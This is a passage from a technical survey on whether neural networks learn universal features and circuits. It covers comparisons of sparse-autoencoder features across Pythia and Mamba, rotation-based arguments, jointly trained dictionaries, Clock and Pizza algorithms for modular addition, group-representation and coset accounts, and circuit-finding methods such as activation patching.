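Here *c* is the cosine of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations across tokens, and *r* is the overall strength of the second feature relative to the first. If *c* is 0.7 and the features have identical activations, so that ρ and *r* are both 1, the error is 0.6, far above the limit of 0.25. Changing *r* can't bring it below 0.51. In each setting of Li's experiments, this error predicted the result of the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs. Two features that barely meet the 0.7 cut-off are therefore similar, but one can't replace the other.

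### Feature splitting and absorption

Two SAEs can also have different features because one divides the same information more finely than the other. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes how a larger SAE may add both new features and narrower versions of features that the smaller SAE already has. Researchers call the addition of narrower versions feature splitting.

Suppose one SAE has a single feature for punctuation, while another has separate features for five equally common punctuation marks. Even if all the activations are equally strong, each narrow feature correlates with the broad one at no more than about 0.45, and a one-to-one matching can pair the broad feature with only one of the five. The SAEs then seem to differ on punctuation, although both represent it. This can happen even with dictionaries of the same size, if one has narrow features for punctuation and broad features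 for legal language, and the other has the reverse.

Absorption is a subtler problem. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Both should activate on "lion", but training favors activating few features at once. The SAE can activate one fewer by adding the information about the letter L to the direction of the "lion" feature and leaving the general feature at zero. The general feature then activates on most words that begin with L but not on "lion". In another SAE, the exception might be "lemon" instead. The two general features would then activate differently on both words, and the two "lion" features would have different directions.

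Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement doesn't vary with the SAE's settings the way absorption does. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test may not suit MLP layers. Ghosh and colleagues found that more data greatly increased the number of matched features but didn't consistently reduce absorption.

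Splitting is a more plausible cause, because agreement falls as dictionaries grow, and a larger dictionary offers more ways to split a broad feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features the model actually uses. This seems right for features that depend on the seed, but is less convincing for those that reappear in nearly all of 96 SAEs.

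### From two transformers to a transformer and Mamba

Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features between models in 2023. They trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, trained an SAE on each, and matched the features by the correlation of their activations. The features of the two models were mostly similar, and they resembled their matches in the other model more than they resembled their own model's neurons. This was an early sign that models share features that a comparison of neurons would miss.

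Wang and colleagues extended the comparison across architectures, from Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, to Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models split text into the same tokens and were trained on the Pile. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer in each model, then ran a million tokens of OpenWebText through them. For each Pythia feature, they took the highest correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba, as Gurnee and colleagues had done for neurons, but without subtracting a rotated baseline. To interpret the result, they used two control comparisons with fewer differences.

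| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model | SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models | SAEs, model seed and order of training data | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | SAEs, training and architecture | 0.74 |

The largest drop is in the first row, where two sets of SAEs on the same model fall 0.19 short of a perfect match. Changing the model's seed widens the gap by 0.05, and changing the architecture widens it by only another 0.02. For more than 60% of Pythia features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model.

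Wang and colleagues' average of 0.81 can be reconciled with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model, because the two studies used different methods. Wang and colleagues used L1-trained SAEs, which depend less on the seed. They also compared activations instead of directions, let several features share a partner and didn't require a match to pass a cut-off.

Wang and colleagues also correlated Pythia's MLP neurons with their closest equivalents in Mamba and found almost no similarity. This result supports using SAE features to compare models with different architectures. It doesn't show whether SAE features match better than neurons in general, because Mamba has no true counterpart to MLP neurons.

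Changing the architecture may reduce feature similarity by somewhat more than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search covered about 590,000 Mamba features but only about 295,000 in the second Pythia model. A larger pool gives each feature more chances of a good match. With only a million tokens of text, some close matches between rare features could also be coincidences.

The result is also limited because most of the best-matching features are very simple. More than 30% of Pythia features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but when Wang and colleagues inspected pairs with correlations near 1, most responded to particular words, prefixes, punctuation marks or digits. These matches are the least surprising, because any language model has to distinguish its input tokens.

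Features with more complex meanings mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features may respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most strongly. Features with extremely low correlations were mostly uninterpretable. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex also tended to match less well. The correlation therefore depends on how simple a feature is as well as how similar it is to its match, so a complex feature with a correlation of 0.6 may still have a counterpart.

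The matched features also appeared in a similar order. A feature in layer *l* of Pythia was most likely to match one near layer 2*l* of Mamba, which is the same relative depth. Matched neurons in GPT-2 similarly tended to lie at similar depths. Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with RWKV, another recurrent architecture, and say that the results support the same conclusion.

### The induction circuit in Mamba

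Shared features don't guarantee shared circuits, so Wang and colleagues also examined induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, a model with an induction circuit predicts "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". In a transformer, at the position of "Lovelace", one attention head records that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a head in a later layer finds that position and copies "Lovelace" from it.

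Mamba has no attention heads. It carries information forward in a state **h**, which each layer updates at every token:

$$\mathbf{h}_i=F_a(\mathbf{c}_i)\circ\mathbf{h}_{i-1}+F_b(\mathbf{c}_i)$$

The circle means the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry. *F*ₐ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, and *F*_b controls what it adds. Both depend on **c**ᵢ, which a short convolution calculates by mixing the signals from the current token and a few tokens before it.

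Wang and colleagues found an induction circuit in Mamba with a structure analogous to the transformer's. The main difference, which they call "off-by-one", is that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, while processing the next token. It can do this because its convolution still has access to the earlier token's signal. In the example, information about "Ada" would enter the state at "Lovelace". This may suit induction well, since the model needs to store the two words as a pair. In Gurnee and colleagues' terms, the two architectures seem to share much of an algorithm but implement it with different components.

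### Do 99.98% of Mamba's features align with Pythia's?

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim about the same two model families in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They compared 12,288 SAE features from the middle of Mamba-130M with 32,768 from the middle of Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They report that 99.98% of the Mamba features align strongly with a Pythia feature.

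The comparison uses the Jaccard overlap of two features, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is active. A feature is active on a token if its activation there is above zero. An overlap of 1 means that the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. A Mamba feature counts as aligned if its overlap with at least one Pythia feature exceeds 0.35.

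The best overlaps all lie between 0.234 and 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.35 after looking at this range, so the 99.98% mostly reflects that choice. At a cut-off of 0.42, the share would be zero. Even the highest overlap isn't an especially close match. If two features are active on the same number of tokens, an overlap of 0.41 means that each is active on only 58% of the other's tokens.

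It is also odd that none of the 12,288 Mamba features has an overlap well above 0.41. Wang and colleagues found many features for particular words and punctuation marks that matched almost perfectly, and such features should score much higher. The measure seems to have saturated, with nearly every feature getting about the same score.

Whether chance could produce that score depends on how often the features activate. If two unrelated features are active on shares *p* and *q* of the tokens, their expected overlap is

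$$J=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

| Share of tokens on which each feature is active | Expected overlap if unrelated |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 52% | 0.35 |
| 58% | 0.41 |

For sparse features, an overlap of 0.35 would be only a partial match, but far above chance. If the features were active on more than half of all tokens, though, random features would overlap just as much. A very common Pythia feature could also match many Mamba features. If it were active on every token, its overlap with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature was active, so any Mamba feature active on 36% of tokens would count as aligned.

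Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often their features activate. They acknowledge that they lack a random baseline and that the difference in dictionary size may inflate the alignment. Shuffling the tokens for one model and repeating the search would provide that baseline. Until someone does this, the 99.98% adds very little to the evidence from Wang and colleagues.

### Features that agree up to a rotation

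In the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* and an accompanying paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), Jordan McCann argues that SAE features are universal only up to an unknown rotation. The argument starts from an experiment in which McCann trained an SAE on one Pythia-70M model and applied it to the activations of eight others that differed only by seed. Explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation, was negative on average from the third layer onward.

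McCann then looked for the rotation or reflection **R** that best fits one model's activations to the other's:

$$\mathbf{R}=\arg\min_{\mathbf{O}}\ \left\lVert \mathbf{A}_N\mathbf{O}-\mathbf{A}_0\right\rVert$$

**A**₀ and **A**_N are tables of the two models' activations on the same tokens, and **O** ranges over all rotations and reflections. After this correction, the explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. A small model trained to match brackets gave similar results. The rotations looked uniformly random in several statistical tests.

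The failed transfer isn't surprising, because a transformer's residual stream has no privileged axes, as Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out. Models trained from two different seeds are therefore unlikely to end up with the same orientation. An SAE trained on one model detects each feature along a fixed direction, and in another model that feature will usually lie along a different one.

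The successful transfer after rotation is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because good reconstruction requires only a similar overall distribution. In the bracket-matching model, the SAE reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as real activations.

A better test is whether each feature activates on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. A rotation thus recovers a good part, but far from all, of what the models share.

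One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the others. The decoder directions of SAEs trained on different Pythia models had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models differ by a uniformly random rotation, corresponding directions should be nearly at right angles, and the best of 4,096 candidates would have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann attributes this to the decoders aligning while the encoders are rotated. But both sets of directions belong to the same activation space, so rotating that space should rotate both.

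The SAEs might explain the high cosines. McCann trained them on about 65,000 tokens, so if they all started from the same random weights, they may have stayed close to them. Their directions would then match regardless of what the models had learned. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed.

McCann also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. According to the post, vectors from one Pythia model have the opposite effect in another. However, the experiment measured only the size of the change in the output distribution, which is never negative. The results show that the vectors disturbed other models more than their own, but not that they pushed those models in the opposite direction. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would fix the problem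 but reports no test of this.

The post presents the rotation as a correction to earlier work, which it says relied on high decoder cosines between models. That is wrong for several of the studies it discusses. Bricken and colleagues matched features by activation, and Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that Lan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did too. Rotating a model's activation space doesn't affect such a match, because each SAE takes activations from its own model and can learn its directions in that model's orientation.

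Lan and colleagues then compared directions, but with measures that ignore rotation. They couldn't have directly computed cos
similarity between features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, because the two models' activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions. McCann's argument is a good reason not to compare raw directions or reuse an SAE across separately trained models, but it doesn't undermine the results from matching activations.

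### One dictionary for several models

Another way to avoid comparing separate dictionaries is to train a single one on several models at once. Each feature then has one activation but a different direction in each model:

$$\mathbf{x}_m\approx\mathbf{b}_m+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_{i,m}$$

The index *m* identifies the model. Because **d** depends on *m*, the models can have different orientations and different numbers of dimensions. The activation *f*ᵢ doesn't depend on *m*, so a feature active in one model is active in all of them.

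Crosscoders learn one set of features for several models together, and researchers mostly use them to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Universal SAEs, developed for vision models, have a harder training task. At each step, the SAE computes feature activations from one randomly chosen model and uses them to reconstruct the activations of every model.

Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE method applies the idea to four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. These models split text differently, so the method cuts it into pieces whose boundaries all four share. Each model has its own encoder, which assigns an activation to every feature in the dictionary. The method scales the four vectors of feature activations to equal length, adds them up and selects the features with the highest totals. In half of the training steps, it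 selects features using only one randomly chosen model's vector. Training uses each model's feature activations to reconstruct the other models' internal activations as well as its own.

Ognev and colleagues trained the other methods on the same models and compared the explained variance on new text, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Reconstructing the same model | Reconstructing another model |
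|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE, one model selecting | 0.803 | – |
| SharedSAE, all models selecting | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – |

When one model selects the features, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs do, but it leaves about 17% more unexplained (a fraction of 0.197 rather than 0.169). Ognev and colleagues also report that the activations of shared features correlate across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of features from separate SAEs matched afterwards.

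Joint training could be imposing some of this agreement. It selects the active features for all four models together, so the same features must be active in every model, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. The method also discourages features useful to only one model, since they take up places that features useful to all four could fill. The finding that most features serve the four models about equally is therefore weak evidence that few features are specific to one model.

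Two results are harder to attribute to the method. When each model selected its features independently, SharedSAE's activations correlated more strongly across models than those of any other method, although training had still rewarded the encoders for producing similar activations. More importantly, feature activations from one model helped to reconstruct another model's activations on text not used to train the encoders or decoders. Joint training can't produce this result unless the models contain related information.

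But related information doesn't imply identical features. The experiments with different seeds suggest that a single model can have many dictionaries of nearly equal quality. Joint training may find one that fits all the models, even if separate SAEs would have divided the same information differently. In the circle example, it would give every model the same starting angle. The models would really have the plane in common, but the three directions would come from the training method.

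Ognev and colleagues also attached new models to a finished dictionary. They kept the shared features fixed and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. These reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as a dedicated SAE would. Since the new models had no influence on the dictionary's features, this is good evidence that the dictionary captures information common to many language models. Showing that a new model uses the same features in its own computation would require intervening on them, as Li did with the image models.

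## Circuits in small networks trained on group operations

Researchers have difficulty checking whether two language models use their shared features in the same circuits, because nobody has a complete list of the circuits that could do a given job. Small networks trained on one mathematical operation are a better test. The task has an exact definition, and researchers can run every possible input and train hundreds of copies from different seeds. If circuits vary even under these conditions, they will probably vary in larger models too. Consistent circuits would be weaker evidence about larger models, since a simple task may have few good solutions.

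### Modular addition as rotation

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clock time, for example, has a modulus of 12. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 2 is at 60 degrees, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on addition modulo 113 also treat it as rotation. The network represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus and *k*, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* go round the circle. The network can then locate the sum without calculating any angles, because

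$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Each candidate answer *c* gets a logit proportional to cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct. With a single frequency, the margin between the correct answer and the closest wrong one is very small. For example, with modulus 113 and frequency 1, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer and 0.998 for an answer that is off by one. At frequency 40, the same wrong answer gets −0.61, so adding up logits from several frequencies, as the networks do, helps separate it from the correct answer.

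These networks also show grokking: they fit their training examples early but answer new ones correctly only much later. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation circuit forms gradually during this delay, before the network loses the components that memorised the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation where the two kinds of circuit compete and differ in efficiency under weight decay. A fair comparison between networks trained from different seeds therefore requires that they have all finished this process.

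### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can solve the same task in another way. They call the method above the Clock. It places both numbers on a circle, adds their angles and compares the result with the position of each candidate answer. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*, which a transformer's attention can help it do.

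The second method, the Pizza, uses the same circle but averages the two points, which takes no multiplication. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling 210 gives 420, which is the same direction as 60, so the answer is again 2. For numbers more than half a circle apart, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction from the average of the angles, but doubling either one gives the same answer. For example, 1 and 11 are at 30 and 330 degrees. These angles average 180, while the midpoint lies in the direction of 0, and doubling either one leads to 0. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, which give the method its name.

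A network can double the angle approximately, using the fact that

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$$

Absolute values are easy to compute. The neurons in these networks apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero, and two such neurons with opposite signs add up to an absolute value. The two methods produce slightly different logits:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

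The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a clock face, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, as are 4 and 10, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums modulo 12 are different (0 and 2). Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. Combining circles with different frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A typical Pizza network reached 32.8% accuracy with one of its circles and 91.4% with three, while a typical Clock network needed three circles to reach 100%.

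Zhong and colleagues use two measures to tell the methods apart.

| Measure | Definition | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | How similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b* (1 means identically) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | How much the logits of correct answers vary among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, relative to their variation over all pairs | 0.85 | 0.17 |

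The Pizza algorithm depends only on the average of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*, because the network multiplies their embeddings.

To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied a transformer's attention from fixed, equal weights on every token to normal input-dependent attention. Networks with nearly fixed attention mostly learned the Pizza, and those with nearly normal attention mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more input-dependent attention to learn the Clock. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once.

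This comparison covers only a minority of the networks. Of the transformers that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Their criterion may exclude some networks that do use circles, because it requires each of the four main directions in the embeddings to follow a single frequency. Even so, finding two algorithms and leaving many networks unexplained is a poor result for universality on such a simple task.

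### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. A group is a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the same collection. One element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and bracketing a longer combination differently doesn't change the result. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group called S₅, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in modular addition, the order can change the result.

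Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn group operations through representations. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, each number can become a 2 × 2 rotation matrix, and each frequency gives a different representation. For S₅, the simplest useful representation is the sign, a single number that is 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Irreducible representations are those that can't be split into smaller ones. Apart from a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything, S₅ has six, with matrices of size 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

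The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. Give each candidate *c* the logit tr(ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)), where *c*⁻¹ is the element that undoes *c* and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If *c* is correct, *c*⁻¹ undoes *ab*, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case. Some representations aren't enough alone. The sign gives its highest logit to 60 of the 120 shuffles, so a network that uses it also needs another representation to choose among them.

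Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. In every combination, the representations a network used explained on average at least 93% of the variance in its embedding and unembedding weights. In one S₅ network, they also removed the part of the activations that corresponded to ρ(*ab*) in the standard size-4 representation. The loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing.

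However, networks varied in which representations they learned. Across 50 seeds on S₅, they most often learned two, typically the sign and the standard representation, but some learned more. The other size-4 representation and the two of size 5 appeared less often, and the one of size 6 never appeared. Networks consistently learned the sign first, but they didn't always learn the others in order of size. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

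Chughtai and colleagues take the recurring algorithm as evidence for weak universality (shared principles) and the varying representations as evidence against strong universality (the same features and circuits). A researcher who studied only their main S₅ network would have found two of the six possible circuits.

For modular addition, some of this variation follows from the task itself. If the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant preserves the rules of addition but turns one frequency into another. The task therefore doesn't favor frequency 3 over frequency 17, so the choice has to come from the seed or from which examples are in the training set. The S₅ results are better evidence against strong universality, because relabelling the shuffles can't turn a representation of size 4 into one of size 5. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still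 find out which representations a network has selected only after training it, and suggests that a theorem about this selection would have to explain the frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues recorded. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the related theoretical question of whether networks learn a group's irreducible representations at all.

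### The dispute over cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S₅ but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the networks rely on cosets and don't multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign.

The shuffles that leave the card in position 5 where it is form a subgroup of S₅, meaning a smaller group inside it, because doing two of them in a row also leaves that card in place. The shuffles that move the card from position 5 to position 2 form a coset of this subgroup, and so do those that move it to position 1, 3 or 4. The subgroup and these four cosets each contain 24 shuffles.

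A neuron can use these sets to test whether two shuffles in a row move the card in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves the card to some position, and the second must move it from there to position 1.

| Middle position | Input if the first shuffle moves card 5 there | Input if the second shuffle moves the card there to position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
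| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The two inputs add up to zero exactly when the positions agree, so a positive total rules out this move. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so a zero output is ambiguous, but a second neuron with the signs reversed outputs a positive value for those totals. There are 25 possible moves of this kind, and knowing which of them happened identifies the combined shuffle.

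Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group of shuffles of six cards. The inputs to most neurons were almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. Interventions also matched the account's predictions. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect, because the two could still cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which removes the ambiguity about negative totals, lowered the loss even though the networks had been trained with ReLU. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) had already reported neurons for the sign and for subgroups or cosets in a network trained on shuffles of four objects.

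Both groups could find good evidence in the same kind of network partly because the two algorithms can produce the same logits. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 equals the number of cards that *ab* and *c* move to the same position, minus one. A network that counts matching positions will therefore fit the formula of Chughtai and colleagues without multiplying matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts are incomplete. Their explanation is easiest to picture for reorderings of four objects. Each reordering corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its four corners, and the matrices for these movements form a representation. Suppose a neuron's input depends on how far one corner lies along a fixed line after such a movement. The input can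 take only four values, one for each place the corner can end up, and the reorderings that send the corner to the same place form a coset. The neuron therefore uses a representation, and its input is also constant on each coset.

Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network must be. A program uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which is useful only if the weights closely follow the explanation. For 45% of the S₅ networks, the guarantee was at least 95%, and the calculation was three times as fast as running every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This is unusually strong evidence that those 45% use the algorithm. The remaining networks may work differently, or they may follow the explanation too loosely for the proof to succeed, so the 45% is not an estimate of how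 many networks share the algorithm.

### One algorithm behind the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions in MLPs are all versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones. For example, to add 9 and 5 modulo 12, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same is 2, so the answer is 2.

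A prime modulus such as 59 doesn't split this way. But a neuron with a given frequency still responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the combination identifies it. They prove that a network with *m* random frequencies and a modulus of *n* will, with probability at least *q*, give the correct answer a total logit more than δ*m* higher than any other, provided that

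$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2q)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

Four frequencies are enough when *n* = 59, *q* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, and eight are enough when *n* = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for the Clock and Pizza architectures and for MLPs. An exception is the MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns about *n*/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

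In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly. They examined the inputs to neurons in the first MLP layer, one frequency at a time. In the Pizza, these inputs should form a disc, because the midpoints of pairs of points on a circle fill its interior. They found the same disc in networks with normal attention, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. After comparing hundreds of networks, they conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

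This is good evidence that the two kinds of network are more alike than they first seemed, but the published Clock and Pizza networks still had very different gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Networks with similar first layers can still differ in how attention or the output works.

A different MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that the disc is a linear projection of the torus, and ask whether universality means that networks learn one shared shape "or linear projections of it".

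### A shared algorithm or a broader description

A unifying account needs to exclude some possibilities, because almost any two solutions look alike when described loosely enough. The torus has the coordinates cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*, which are the two circular embeddings side by side. Any layer that receives a weighted sum of two such embeddings will therefore contain the torus or a projection of it. The account excludes the Clock, whose multiplication isn't a projection, and embeddings that don't use circles. But it would be true of any network that places numbers on circles and then adds the embeddings, whatever the later layers did.

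Approximate cosets have a similar weakness. A neuron that follows a sine wave is always active on one continuous stretch of its circle, and the definition allows stretches of any length. Its activity on an approximate coset therefore follows mathematically from the sine wave and is not a separate discovery. It is more informative that networks with different architectures learn sine waves, and that most need only a logarithmic number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also found that networks trained with a modulus of 66, which is not prime, tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, which the definition does not guarantee.

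McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, and it describes networks that share an algorithm but implement it differently. The evidence therefore still best fits weak universality, as Chughtai and colleagues define it. Whether one account covers all groups is still open. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for shuffles.

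Some evidence suggests that language models also place numbers on circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines movement around a circle and along a line, and that these helices affect the models' answers to arithmetic problems. They propose that the models add using a version of the Clock. The research post *a geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module that computes with several circles, including one that repeats every 100 numbers.

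There is stronger evidence that the circles recur across networks than that any particular algorithm for using them does. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how small networks with circular embeddings work, even though they could test every input, so finding a helix in a language model doesn't settle how the model adds. The frequencies may also be less arbitrary in language models, because decimal notation gives periods such as 10 and 100 a special role, whereas addition modulo a prime treats all nonzero frequencies alike. Two language models might therefore have more similar frequencies than two small networks do.

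## Circuits in language models

Researchers can't run a language model on every possible input, so they pick one narrow task and test which components the model uses for it. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads that does this in GPT-2 small. Researchers have since investigated whether the same circuit appears in other models and whether models use it for other tasks.

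### How researchers find a circuit

The components of a circuit are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, each of which contains all the MLP neurons in one layer. The simplest way to test a component is to disable it, which is called ablation. This shows whether the component matters but not what information it carries.

Activation patching gets closer to that by using two inputs with different answers. The second input might end with "Mary gave a drink to", making the answer "John". Researchers run the model on both inputs, then rerun it on the first, replacing one head's output with that head's output from the second. If the logit of "Mary" falls relative to that of "John", the head carries information about which name appears twice.

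A head can affect the prediction directly or through later heads. Path patching separates these effects by letting a change in the head's output reach only certain components while holding the others at their original values. Researchers work backwards through the model, first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on.

Patching requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once:

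$$\hat{e}_c=\left(\mathbf{a}_c(x')-\mathbf{a}_c(x)\right)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \mathbf{a}_c}$$

Here **a** with the subscript *c* is the output of component *c*, *x* and *x*′ are the original and altered inputs, and *L* measures success on the task. The last factor, the gradient, is the rate at which *L* changes with the component's output. If the output is 2 on the original input and −1 on the altered one, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is (−1 − 2) × 0.5 = −1.5. The estimate fails when the gradient is near zero at the original input, so a method called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Another method, RelP, treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when calculating the gradient.

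The components or connections with the largest scores form the circuit. Researchers then check that the circuit is faithful, meaning it still does the task when they replace all activations outside it with those from the altered input. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

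The circuit found for a task depends heavily on the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same tasks and models. For a given task, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method made more difference than changing the task, so a mismatch between circuits from two studies may be weak evidence that the models differ.

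Comparing circuits between models is harder still, because attention heads, like neurons, have no fixed order. Researchers can count the heads that two circuits in the same model share, but between models they mostly compare the heads' roles, such as "attends to a name and copies it", and how those roles connect. This tests whether the models share an algorithm, a looser standard than the neuron-by-neuron matching that Gurnee and colleagues required.

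### Induction heads and successor heads

The induction head is the best-supported example of a shared role. It is the later of the two heads in the transformer's induction circuit. In a text of the form A B … A, the earlier head records at B that the previous token was A. At the second A, the induction head uses that record to find B and raises B's logit.

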